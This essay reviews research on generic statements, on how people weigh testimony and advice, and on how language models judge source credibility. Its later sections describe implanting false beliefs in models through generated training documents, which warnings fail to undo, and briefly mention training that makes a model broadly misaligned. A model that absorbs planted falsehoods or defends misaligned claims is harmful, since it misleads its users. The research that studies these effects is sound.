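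Sentences about habits gave a stronger test because the experimenters could set the frequency themselves. Participants learned, for example, that someone had done something three times in the past year, which is enough for many people to agree that she climbs mountains but not that she runs. Across 93 such cases, the model explained 89% of the variation, compared with 33% for frequency alone and 30% for a fixed threshold.

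They then tested causal statements, and changed what people expected instead of measuring it. Participants imagined testing herbs that might make an alien animal sleepy, and saw results for other herbs. In some versions all the herbs worked about equally well, and in others many did almost nothing. The model predicts that, for a given success rate, people will be more willing to endorse "this herb makes the animals sleepy" when most other herbs fail. Participants' endorsements shifted as predicted.

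### Counting cases and generalizing by default

The linguist Ariel Cohen had earlier proposed a theory based on probability, but with definite thresholds. He holds that some generics are true if a member of the kind is more likely than not to have the property, and others are true if it is more likely to have the property than a member of comparable kinds is. He handles "robins lay eggs" by counting only robins that could reproduce by laying eggs or in some comparable way, which leaves out the males. Tessler and Goodman can explain the sentence without leaving out the males, because the average rate of egg-laying across other kinds is low.

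Cohen also gave two examples that are hard to explain if the truth of a generic depends on counting instances. "Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers" would sound false even if all nine justices happened to have even numbers. "Mary handles the mail from Antarctica" sounds true if her office has given her that job, even if no such mail has ever arrived.

Tessler and Goodman reply that the relevant prevalence is a prediction about the next case. You would give the next justice a 50% chance of having an even number, whatever numbers the present nine have. They tested this by telling people that John had smoked three times in the past month but quit yesterday, and similar stories about other habits. Agreement with habitual sentences such as "John smokes" averaged 85% without news like John's quitting and 29% with it. The model explained 93% of the variation when it used people's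 forecasts, and 3% when it used past frequency. This is good evidence for their reply, but much of the difficulty now lies in explaining how people make the forecasts.

The philosopher Bernhard Nickel raised another objection to majority thresholds. "Elephants live in Africa and Asia" is true, but most elephants can't live in Africa if most live in Asia. A model with an uncertain threshold can account for this. Its listener expects nearly all elephants to live in Africa after hearing "elephants live in Africa", then infers a lower threshold after hearing "and Asia".

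The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie rejects thresholds altogether. She argues that generics express the mind's default way of generalizing, which children use before they can handle quantities. On her account, a few instances are enough if the property is characteristic of the kind, such as how an animal reproduces, or if it is strikingly dangerous. Otherwise nearly all members must have it. The exceptions must also lack the property without having a rival one in its place. Male robins don't count against "robins lay eggs", because they don't bear young in some other way, but they do count against "robins are female", because being male is a rival to being female.

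Leslie's main argument is that generics seem more basic than quantifiers. By some measures young children understand them earlier, and adults who read "most spiders shed their skin" tend to remember it as "spiders shed their skin", but not the reverse. Leslie and her colleagues also found that people judged sentences like "all ducks lay eggs" true 51% of the time, as if they had heard the generic. The figure fell to 19% when participants first answered questions about exceptions. *Giving Generic Language Another Thought* offers a rival explanation: people silently limit "all ducks" to the relevant ones or take "all" loosely.

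Tessler and Goodman answer that their model could itself describe the default, as belief updating with a loose threshold. That seems possible, since describing a simple mental operation may take complicated mathematics. They say less about differences in kind between generics. It makes sense to say that dogs have four legs by virtue of being dogs, but not that barns are red by virtue of being barns. They attribute such differences to the listener's wider knowledge of dogs and barns, but in doing so they concede that a listener can learn more from a generic than how common the property is.

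Evidence about dangerous properties could help decide between the theories, but it is mixed. Leslie gives generics about such properties a separate rule, while in the threshold model they are acceptable at low prevalence simply because the properties are rare in other kinds. *Generics and Alternatives* measures how assertable a generic is by subtracting the property's prevalence in comparable kinds from its prevalence in the kind described. Using the figures in the table, the difference is only 4 points for mosquitoes but 30 for egg-laying robins, so a theory of this type has reason to give danger extra weight. In *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) report three experiments in which danger made people more willing to accept a generic, but perhaps by less than earlier work had suggested. Reuter and colleagues found no clear effect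 of danger on the minimum prevalence people required.

### Generics about groups of people

"Boys don't cry" has the same form as "ducks lay eggs", and several researchers have suggested that such sentences help spread stereotypes. Cella and colleagues found that the gap between how common a trait must be for people to accept a generic and how common they infer it to be from the generic was as large for invented groups of people as for invented animals. In a separate test without generics, participants expected members of a human group to vary more than animals of one species, an expectation that generics seem to override.

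Generics may also suggest why a group has a property. In a 2012 study by Marjorie Rhodes and colleagues, people read a picture book about an invented group called Zarpies. Those who read "Zarpies sleep in tall trees" were more inclined to treat Zarpie traits as inborn than those who read "this Zarpie sleeps in tall trees". But the two sentences differ in the number of Zarpies they describe as well as in grammar. Neufeld and colleagues describe a later study in which "most Zarpies" led people to generalize about as much as the plain generic did, and neither made them treat the traits as more inborn. Replacing generics with "most" or "usually" may therefore do little to stop stereotypes, and giving an actual percentage would probably do more.

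### Generics in extracted facts

Programs that collect facts from text often reduce a sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, and mark the result as true. Marking "mosquitoes carry malaria" as true is correct, but the label is a very poor guide to whether a particular mosquito is infected. Marking "robins are female" as false would be just as unhelpful, since half of robins are female. A program that read every generic as "nearly all" would find a contradiction between "elephants live in Africa" and "elephants live in Asia".

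The program should therefore record the truth of the sentence separately from the frequency it conveys. If the text states a frequency, the program should store that figure with its source. Otherwise, it can estimate a range from how common the property is in comparable kinds, but should label the estimate as its own inference. In the earlier example with two possible prevalences, the program should store both after one reliable generic, with a 61% chance that the prevalence is 0.3 and a 39% chance that it is 0.01.

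A summary can easily turn "the drug reduced pain in this trial" into the generic "the drug reduces pain". *Generics in science communication* found mismatches in how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such conclusions. Overall, participants took generics to apply more widely than past-tense claims, but rated the past-tense claims as more credible. A program that stores only the generic version therefore broadens the claim and loses the wording that participants found more credible.

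## How people weigh testimony and advice

To test whether people follow Bayes' rule, an experimenter can ask each participant, before the report, how probable a claim is and how likely the source would be to assert it if it were true and if it were false. The experimenter then uses Bayes' rule to calculate a predicted posterior from those answers and compares it with what the participant believes after the report. In the library example, the predicted posterior is 0.63. A participant who ends at 0.45 has treated the report as if its likelihood ratio were about 1.9 instead of 4.

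This tests whether her beliefs are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate, so a person who trusts horoscopes could pass. Many experiments use a looser test that checks only whether beliefs move in the right direction.

### Who says it and what they say

In Bayesian models, qualities of a source such as expertise and honesty strengthen one another's effects. Suppose an expert's beliefs about a yes-or-no question are right 90% of the time and a layman's 60%, and that a dishonest speaker of either kind would assert the claim whatever she believed. If each speaker is 90% likely to be honest, an expert's assertion raises the probability of the claim from 0.5 to 0.83, and a layman's raises it to 0.58. If each is only 30% likely to be honest, the figures are 0.57 and 0.52, so expertise hardly matters. In 2016 Adam Harris and colleagues tested a model of appeals to expert opinion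 that separates expertise from trustworthiness in this way, and people's ratings were broadly consistent with it.

Collins and colleagues describe similar results for an invented energy drink called FIZZ. People read a recommendation for the drink that contained either facts and figures or anonymous opinions, and came from either a consumer watchdog or a circular email. In studies of this kind, good arguments from reliable sources convince people more than the sum of the separate effects of argument and source.

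When there are several witnesses, how well their stories fit together also matters. Suppose two independent witnesses describe a burglar's escape, each is four times as likely to make her claim if it is true than if it is false, and the prior probability that both claims are true is 0.1. If the claims are usually both true or both false, with a 0.8 chance that both are false, the two reports raise the probability that both are true to 0.57. If instead there is a 0.8 chance that exactly one is true, they raise it only to 0.33. In *Bayesian rationality in evaluating multiple testimonies*, Harris and Hahn (2009) tested a version of Bayes' theorem that makes this effect explicit. They concluded that people were sensitive to every relevant factor in the theorem, including prior beliefs, the witnesses' reliability and the coherence of their reports, which is a weaker finding than a match between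 people's judgments and the predicted numbers.

Collins and colleagues tested whether an implausible claim lowers trust in the person who makes it, as the models of Bovens and Hartmann and of Olsson both predict. In one scenario, Michael, described as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, recommended either plenty to drink or valium for a severe cough. Some participants rated how convincing the claim was, from 0 to 10, before and after learning who had made it. Others rated Michael's reliability before and after learning what he had claimed. The first two experiments had 99 and 131 participants, recruited largely through a Swedish university. The repeats had 79 each, recruited online.

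| Average change on the 0–10 scale | First experiments | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim, reliable source | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief in the claim, unreliable source | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Trust in the source, expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Trust in the source, unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

The last figure is too close to zero to show whether trust fell. This may be because participants in the repeat of the first experiment on belief didn't find the "unexpected" claims very unexpected. The claims' average initial rating was 4.31 in the repeat, compared with 2.96 in the original. If we treat those ratings as probabilities, and assume the source is equally likely to be reliable or to answer by coin toss, Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts a drop in trust of 13 percentage points in the original experiment and 4 in the repeat.

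A further experiment tested 416 people without mentioning reliability to them. Participants read that Michael had told somebody about the cough remedy and later said that a new medicine called Fluentem could prevent heart attacks. They rated only the second claim. Across five such scenarios, they rated it 0.64 points higher when the first claim was expected. People apparently used the first claim to judge the source without being asked.

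The second row of the table is harder to interpret. Collins and colleagues take it as evidence that people treat some sources as anti-reliable, which Olsson's model allows and Bovens and Hartmann's doesn't. But participants first saw each claim without a source, and they may have assumed that it came from somebody reasonably well informed. Learning that it came from a drug addict would then remove that support, so their belief would fall even if they thought his word was uninformative rather than evidence against the claim. The distinction matters in practice because, as Merdes and colleagues point out, if few people lie systematically, a listener who ignores the possibility may end up with more accurate beliefs than one who allows for it.

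### How far people move towards advice

Studies of advice usually use numbers. A participant, called the judge, estimates something such as the distance between two cities, sees an adviser's estimate, and may then revise her own. The weight of advice is the share of the gap that she closes:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone estimates a distance at 400 km, reads an adviser's estimate of 500 km and settles on 430 km, she has moved 30% of the way towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.3. This is a typical result. In 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger called the tendency to favour one's own estimate egocentric discounting. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) combined 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. They also found signs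 of publication bias, which suggest the true figure is somewhat lower.

The usual standard for the weight on advice is 0.5, because averaging two equally good and independent estimates cancels some of the error in each. More generally, if the judge's typical error is s and the adviser's is a, and neither is biased, the best weight is s²/(s² + a²). The same formula shows how inaccurate an adviser would have to be to deserve the weight that people gave.

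| How the study described the adviser | Average weight of advice | Adviser's error that would justify it (judge's own = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| In terms suggesting poor advice | 0.32 | 1.46 |
| In neutral terms | 0.37 | 1.30 |
| In terms suggesting good advice | 0.48 | 1.04 |

By this standard, people treated good advisers as slightly less accurate than themselves. They may also have given poor advisers too much weight, since an adviser whose errors are twice as large as yours should get a weight of only 0.2.

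Yaniv proposes that judges discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimates but not for the adviser's. Consistent with this, people take more advice when they say they know little or find the question hard, although Bailey and colleagues note that a 2018 study by Trouche and others challenges Yaniv's explanation. The explanation also seems incomplete as a justification for discounting, because the adviser presumably had reasons too, and not seeing them is no evidence that they were bad.

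Anchoring could also contribute, if judges start from their first number and adjust too little. But it can't be the only cause, because the weight they give advice changes with the description of the adviser, even though they have a first number every time. The weight also depends on the kind of question. When advisers were described neutrally, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as sales forecasts.

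Perhaps judges expect advisers to be less accurate than they are themselves. An individual judge might be right, but in many studies the advisers are other participants, and people can't all be more accurate than the average of their group.

A better defence of discounting combines private reasons with a sensible prior. Suppose everyone's typical error is 10 km on half the questions and 30 km on the other half. You can tell which kind each question is for you, but not which kind it is for your adviser. The best weight on her estimate is 0.17 when your typical error is 10 km and 0.64 when it is 30 km. The average is 0.40, almost exactly what Bailey and colleagues found, although nobody in the example overrates himself. An average below one half is therefore weak evidence of bias unless the experimenter also knows how well people can judge their own accuracy.

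This defence is weaker when the advisers are good. Some studies present the advice as the average of several people's estimates, and averaging four independent estimates halves the typical error. In the same example, the right average weight for an average of four estimates would be 0.66. A weight of 0.48 would be right only if the advice were about a fifth more accurate than one person's estimate.

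How much accuracy you lose by discounting advice also depends on the adviser. If you and your adviser are equally accurate, giving the advice a weight of 0.39 leaves your typical error only about 2% above the minimum. If your adviser's errors are half the size of yours, a weight of 0.48 leaves it 28% above the minimum. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) found in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* that, for a sizeable range of differences in ability, weighting advice imperfectly still beats both simple averaging and picking one estimate.

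### One expert quoted four times

When several people agree, a listener has to decide how many of them to count as independent sources. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave 240 people invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four favourable articles that cited four different experts, another read four that all cited the same one, and a third read a single favourable article. Everyone also read one unfavourable article. On a 0–100 scale, people who read four experts were 15 points more confident than those who read the single favourable article, and people who read one expert cited four times were 13 points more confident. Participants mostly remembered which experts they had read about, so they hadn't simply missed the repetition.

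The result was much the same when the articles were student essays, whose writers could not check the experts' claims. But when the question was whether a bear had been on a school campus, four separate eyewitnesses added 23 points, while one eyewitness quoted four times added only 4.

The first result may be partly reasonable, because four reporters who choose the same expert may know that she is good. Suppose experts are right either 90% or 60% of the time, in equal numbers, and each reporter independently is twice as likely to pick one of the better ones. Her prediction then has a likelihood ratio of 4 if one reporter cites her and 7.5 if four do. Four independent experts who agree would have a combined ratio of 256, so the reporters' choice of expert can explain why repetition helps, but not why it helps as much as independent agreement. To explain that, participants must also have doubted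 that the four economists were independent, perhaps because economists tend to use the same data.

Saoirse Connor Desai's team tested this explanation by telling people more about how the original sources had reached their conclusions. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) reports that this reduced the illusion. People gave more weight to agreement among the sources when the experiment made clear that the sources were independent.

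The number of repetitions matters too. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops. The first few posts raised confidence about equally whether they cited one expert or several. After that, confidence levelled off among people who saw the same expert again but kept rising among those who saw new ones. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, showed the same pattern. Both experiments excluded participants who couldn't say roughly which experts they had seen, so the results may overstate how well people in general discount repetition.

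Average results hide large differences between people. Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, asked 75 people to judge 60 claims each, before and after reading four posts about each claim. Nearly all of them changed their judgments more when the posts agreed than when they split two against two. But only 22% were reliably more persuaded when the posts had separate sources, and 8% were more persuaded when the posts shared a source. Separate sources had no greater advantage for claims that an eyewitness could settle than for other claims, which casts doubt on Yousif and colleagues' suggestion that the bear story differed because its truth was easier to know.

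People can also judge informants by whether they agree with one another. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,197 participants, who thought informants who agreed were more accurate and more competent, even when participants knew nothing else about them. The inference was weaker, as it should be, when the informants shared a bias.

### Believing by default

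The often-quoted figure that people correctly tell lies from truths about 54% of the time comes from a 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo. It is the average of the 61% of true statements that listeners correctly accepted and the 47% of lies they correctly rejected, so listeners leaned towards belief. The psychologist Timothy Levine built his truth-default theory around this lean. It holds that people ordinarily take others to be honest, without considering the alternative, until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie or a conflict with known facts.

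Believing nearly everyone is a good policy if most speech is honest. Bond and DePaulo's rates come mainly from tests in which about half the statements are lies. Suppose that outside the laboratory only one statement in ten is a lie. Believing every statement would then be correct 90% of the time, while judging each speaker with the accuracy found in their review would be correct 60% of the time. A speaker who seemed to be lying would still be 88% likely to be honest. Rejecting the statement makes sense only if believing a lie would do more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a truth. A Bayesian with evidence this weak would also believe nearly everyone.

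The argument depends on the proportion of lies, which is surely higher in some settings. A listener who kept the same default when negotiating over a used car would be easy to exploit. Honest speakers can also be wrong. Merdes and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that what people say is more often true than not, since communication would otherwise hardly be worthwhile. But they add that it is often impossible to know how likely a statement is to be true in a particular case.

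Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argued in 2010 that people must have evolved ways of filtering what they hear, because listeners who didn't benefit from communication on average would stop listening. They called these filters epistemic vigilance, and argued that people check both the source and the plausibility of the content. Mercier has since argued that people are more likely to reject good information than to accept bad. Egocentric discounting, the tendency to give advice too little weight relative to one's own opinion, fits that view. The evolutionary argument is weaker for media in which a listener may never learn who started a story.

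Both views are compatible with a Bayesian listener who starts with a high prior on honesty and lowers it when a claim is implausible. They differ on whether people check all the time or only once something makes them suspicious, and an experiment that records only final beliefs can't easily settle this. Collins and colleagues' participants lowered their opinion of Michael without being asked to, which suggests continuous checking, but his advice about valium may have made them suspicious.

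### Departures by people's own standards

Almost any single response to testimony can be defended by supposing a different prior, but it is harder to excuse people who break a rule they accept. In another of Yousif and colleagues' experiments, participants first said whether agreeing articles would be more believable if each cited its own source or if all cited the same one. Half chose separate sources, a third saw no difference and 16% chose the shared source. Yet among those who chose separate sources, confidence rose by 20 points with four experts and by 14 with one repeated expert, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison included only about 80 people, so they may have discounted the repetition a little, but nowhere near fully.

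People discount repetition only weakly, which is therefore a fairly robust departure from Bayesian reasoning, at least for a handful of reports on matters that need expertise. They probably also adjust too little for how good an adviser is, because a weight of 0.48 is too low for any adviser who is much more accurate than the judge. The evidence of error is much weaker when people favour their own estimate over a peer's or believe a stranger who might be lying, since a well-informed Bayesian could do the same.

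## Whether language models track the credibility of sources

People take some account of who is speaking, even if they adjust too little for repetition and expertise. Language models also have to judge how far to trust a source, both when a prompt contains a web page or a pasted message and during training, when the documents come from careful and careless authors alike. A model may lack information about which sources are reliable, or have it but fail to use it when a source appears in the prompt. It may also learn as much from unreliable training documents as from reliable ones.

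### Knowing which outlets are reliable

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed vision-language models, which read images as well as text, screenshots of news articles on dull topics such as infrastructure. They changed the outlet's name at the top, asked whether the source was credible, and measured how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no". For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the odds on "yes" were about 550 to 1 for the *New York Times* and 1 to 100 for the *National Enquirer*. Its ranking of eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few outlets (the 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 1), and the model made some errors, such as ranking the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*.

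Models' credibility ratings agree less closely with professional ratings across a broader range of sources. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested models on 132 news sites, both popular and obscure. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with a score that combines several sets of professional ratings.

### Applying the knowledge to a claim

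Ashkinaze and colleagues mainly tested whether models act on such knowledge. They ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models. In each trial, the model first answered a numerical question, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. The experimenters then told it that a named site gave a certain figure, and asked for its answer again. That figure was the true one multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, and good and bad sites were equally likely to be given each multiplier.

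Source discernment here is the rank correlation between how far a model moved its answer and how reliable the site was. A score of 0 means that reliability made no difference, and the models scored between 0.02 and 0.06. When two sites gave the same figure for the same question, models moved further for the more reliable site only 51–52% of the time, barely above chance. This comparison avoids pooling questions whose answers differ greatly in size, which could hide a weak effect. Overall, the models' movement correlated more with a site's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03), though both correlations are tiny.

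In another version, the model had to rate the site's reliability before revising its answer. Source discernment was then 0.089 measured against the professional ratings, but 0.46 measured against the model's own. The models' revisions therefore followed their own opinions of the sites much more closely than the sites' actual reliability, so part of the failure is that they misjudge the sites. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that models also fail to apply their own ratings fully, since 0.46 is far below 1. That is probably right, but even an ideal listener would score below 1, because it should hardly revise an answer it already knows, whatever the source.

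The correlation of 0.46 may also overstate how much the models used what they knew about the sites. The prompt included the site's figure, so an implausible figure could have lowered both the rating and the size of the revision, as the witness models predict. If professional reliability affected the revisions only through the models' ratings, the correlation between reliability and revision would be roughly 0.46 × 0.41, or 0.19. The actual correlation was half that, which suggests that the ratings partly reflected something other than the site.

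The results were similar when Ashkinaze and colleagues presented the claim to two of the models as a snippet retrieved from the web, which makes the models' behaviour harder to defend as reasonable distrust of a user's account of what a site reported. A better defence is that a site's general reputation may be weak evidence of whether it has copied a statistic correctly.

The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, so even the newest is now well behind the current generation. The newer and larger ones were better at moving their answers towards true figures and away from false ones, but no better at telling credible sites from unreliable ones.

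### When the prompt describes the source

Models respond more to reliability when the prompt states it. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a sentence attributing a wrong answer to a source. The table shows how often models that had first answered correctly switched to that wrong answer, for each stated level of source accuracy.

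| Model | Correct 20% of the time | Correct 50% | Correct 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Bayes' rule suggests that GPT-5.4 did not do best of the four models. Suppose a model gives probability p to its own answer and spreads the rest evenly over the others, and the source's mistakes are also spread evenly. The model should then switch whenever the source's accuracy is higher than p. The four models got only 43–59% of the questions right without help, so they should often switch to the answer of a source that is right 90% of the time. Gemma switched most often when the source was supposedly that accurate, and its pattern is closest to that of a Bayesian listener. The stated accuracy hardly affected GPT-5.4, which usually kept its answer, or Qwen,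 which often switched.

Ravikiran and Vohra don't call any of these rates too high or too low, because they didn't measure the models' confidence. They also didn't measure how often a model switches to the same wrong answer for no particular reason, so the smallest rates may be noise. They turned off extended reasoning where they could.

In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models a track record instead of a percentage. Two villagers had forecast the level of a river for 20 weeks, and one was right 18 times and the other 10. The models then judged how likely a new forecast was to be true. They rated it between 15.5 and 41.1 points higher, out of 100, when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the other did. The difference would be 36 points for a Bayesian listener who initially credited each villager with one true and one false report and thought the new forecast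 equally likely to be true or false.

GPT-5, one of these models, had a difference of 19 points in Guan's test but a source discernment of only 0.03 in Ashkinaze and colleagues' test, so newer models alone can't explain the contrast between the tests. In Guan's test, the prompt included evidence about the source that concerned the same kind of question. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' test, the model had to recall a site's reputation and decide whether it was relevant to, say, the number of teachers in Angola.

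The models Guan tested also gave a forecaster's record more weight on some topics than on others. When the villagers explained a fever or some other event by a hidden natural cause, five of the six models still favoured the better forecaster by 18 to 30 points. When the villagers blamed spirits, the difference was at most 6 points. Low priors explain only part of this. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the spiritual claims a probability of 3.7% before anyone endorsed them. Applying the full record on river forecasts would have produced a difference of about 16 points, but the actual difference was 0.3. The model seems to have treated skill at forecasting rivers as little evidence of knowledge about spirits, which is sensible.

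### Experts, majorities and impressive numbers

Calling a source an expert can sway a language model more than saying that most people agree or giving the source's accuracy rate. In Ravikiran and Vohra's test, telling a model that "a subject expert" had chosen the wrong answer made it switch 41.1% of the time, compared with 12.5% when it was told that most people had chosen it. All four models also switched more often when the source was called an expert than when it was described as correct 90% of the time.

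In another of Guan's experiments, models read obscure New Age statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People in 24 countries had found the statements more credible from a scientist, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. The models instead preferred the spiritual leader or showed no difference, but mostly switched to the scientist when Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics. The two studies are compatible if models find speakers more credible when their role matches the subject. A "subject expert" matches every question by definition, but a scientist has no special standing on New Age ideas. This explanation is tentative because Guan used only two statements of each kind.

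Language models can also treat the style of a claim as a sign of its quality. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as customer retention. They measured influence with an index similar to the weight of advice, which is 0 if the model follows the other sources and 1 if it follows the one under study. A source that disagreed with all three others had little influence if it only stated a figure. It had a lot if it described a plausible method, and still more if it added statistics.

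Impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence in the thread as valid ones did. In one example, a survey of 2,400 customers supposedly measured retention to within 0.03 percentage points, when the true margin would be about 1.7 points. When asked to review this claim alone, the models spotted the problem at least 95% of the time. In the thread, the reasoning that five of the models wrote out questioned the impossible margin in only 12–29% of cases, and they often followed the source anyway.

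Pradhan and Goley also told the models exactly which statistical checks to make, and this made two of them more selective. The influence of impossible statistics fell by 0.39 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.22 for GPT-5.4, while the influence of valid ones fell by 0.18 and 0.04. The checklist didn't help Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen or OLMo. Pradhan and Goley concluded that it produced only general suspicion, which seems a little too negative given the results for Opus and GPT-5.4. Such a checklist is unrealistic in practice, however, because it requires knowing the flaw in advance.

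### Learning a fact and hearing it from someone

A model can also discount a claim only because someone reported it. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a situation, a hypothesis about it and a new piece of information that made the hypothesis more or less likely. The prompt introduced the information either as something "you learned" or with "Someone said that". Jhang tested 15 model configurations, including more recent models such as gpt-6.1-sol, claude-sonnet-5.5 and gemini-3.8-flash.

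In 13 of the 15 configurations, the probability moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less in the expected direction when the information was worded as a report. For gpt-6.1-sol, the average movement fell from 25.3 points to 19.9. The other two configurations showed no clear difference. Nobody knows how much smaller the movement should be for a report, so the result shows that most models distinguish the two wordings, but not that they do so well.

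Reported information also moved the probability in the wrong direction more often (11.7% rather than 9.2% of the time for gpt-6.1-sol). Merely discounting the report wouldn't reverse the direction of a listener's update. One possible reason is that "someone said that" can suggest doubt, since a speaker who believed the claim could have just asserted it.

### Learning more from reliable documents

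Training poses a harder problem, because a model is rewarded for predicting the words of a document whether or not they are true. Even so, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) found that a model can come to learn more from one source than another.

They replaced the names of famous people with invented aliases and trained a small model, Pythia 2.8B, in two stages. In the first stage, the model saw definitions of aliases, along with questions and answers about them. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" meant that xyz stood for Cleopatra, and "qwerty" was one of two random tags that could begin a definition. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers, which would treat xyz as a queen in this example, while definitions with the other tag never did. In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases,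 some with each tag, but no questions about them.

When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered better for those whose definitions had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference. The model must have learned in the first stage which tag was worth learning from, and this changed how it learned later. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning. A listener does something similar when she checks a witness's past reports against the facts and uses the results to decide how much to trust new ones.

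The effect was small, and it appeared only in models with at least a billion parameters and only when the person's name came last in the definition. When the researchers asked directly which name an alias stood for, definitions with a tag the model had never seen before worked better than those with the reliable tag. They couldn't explain this, though the reliable tag did better when they combined the two stages.

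### Documents that announce they are false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, looked for a similar effect in more natural text and didn't find one. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that all supported a false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained model repeated the claim, used it in related tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, and often defended it when challenged. Researchers in the field usually mean this kind of behavior when they say that a model believes something.

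The researchers then rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to no one. The attribution did not affect how strongly the model believed the claims. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags perfectly predicted which definitions would help with later questions, whereas the names in the cake documents had no such predictive value, and documents from every source agreed with one another.

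In a more surprising test, each document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The warning weakened the model's belief in egregious claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones, even when the warning identified exactly which parts were false. The model could recognize that the documents were untrustworthy if asked, but it evidently didn't use that ability while learning from them.

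In the one treatment that worked, the researchers trained the model on conversations whose instructions listed the false claims and told it to pretend they were true. Without those instructions, the model no longer believed the claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that it had learned to play a role without changing its ordinary beliefs. Having the claims in the instructions may also have left it less to memorize, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the detailed warnings also summarized the claims.

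Later work found the same problem with other labels. *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news report on a study called *Negation Neglect*, describes models trained on documents claiming that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic 100 metres race. The models still treated the claim as true when the documents were labelled as fiction or as coming from a debunked conspiracy website. Stating the correct answer helped more, but models still expressed belief in the false claims 39.9% of the time on average.

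In an informal follow-up, the LessWrong user gabeorosan found that a plain statement that a document was false had little effect on a model's belief in its claims, but that attributing the document to a known fiction writer, or citing a credible expert who denied the claim, reduced belief significantly. The suggested reason is that ordinary text contains many examples of novelists inventing things and experts correcting errors, but few documents that begin with a statement that they are false. If so, a model may need to have seen examples of what a label implies before it can use the label in learning, and developers might do better to train models on text that marks sources consistently.

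### What probes can establish

In these experiments, researchers infer a model's beliefs from its behavior. Researchers also look for beliefs in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the activations whether a statement is true or an outlet is credible. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information that predicts these labels, but the model may not use that information, and the information may be about something that is only correlated with truth or credibility. If the probe fails, the activations may still contain the information in a form that this kind of probe didn't detect.

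Liao and Cao's first probe separated credible outlets from others perfectly, even in the model's first layer, but this was misleading because the probe could distinguish the outlets by name. They then trained a probe on some outlets and tested it on others, which worked best at layer 19. To find out whether the model used this information, they copied activations between versions of an article that differed only in the outlet's name. This began to change the model's verdict at around layer 19. Adjusting the activations directly also made the outlet's name less likely to override weaknesses in the article. These interventions are much better evidence than a probe alone that the model uses information about credibility. However, the model was answering a question about the source, and a good newspaper can still be credible after publishing one poor article.

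Probes of belief are harder to interpret. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, ordinary truth probes classified many of the implanted falsehoods as true. A stricter probe, trained partly on examples of implanted claims, still distinguished all but the most plausible falsehoods from real facts in most cases. This doesn't show that the model disbelieved them, because the generated documents used unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have detected traces of that wording.

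Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used probes to study models playing historical figures. A model playing Darwin might say that light travels through an invisible ether. They scaled the probes' scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1, then measured how much training raised the scores of falsehoods that fitted the role. They also counted how often the model defended these falsehoods when challenged. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

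| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Longer training in a character's values and outlook | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training that makes a model broadly misaligned | 0.28 | 56% |

The comparison is rough because the misaligned model was tested on different statements, such as denials of historical atrocities. But it shows that a model can defend a claim firmly while its probe score hardly changes.

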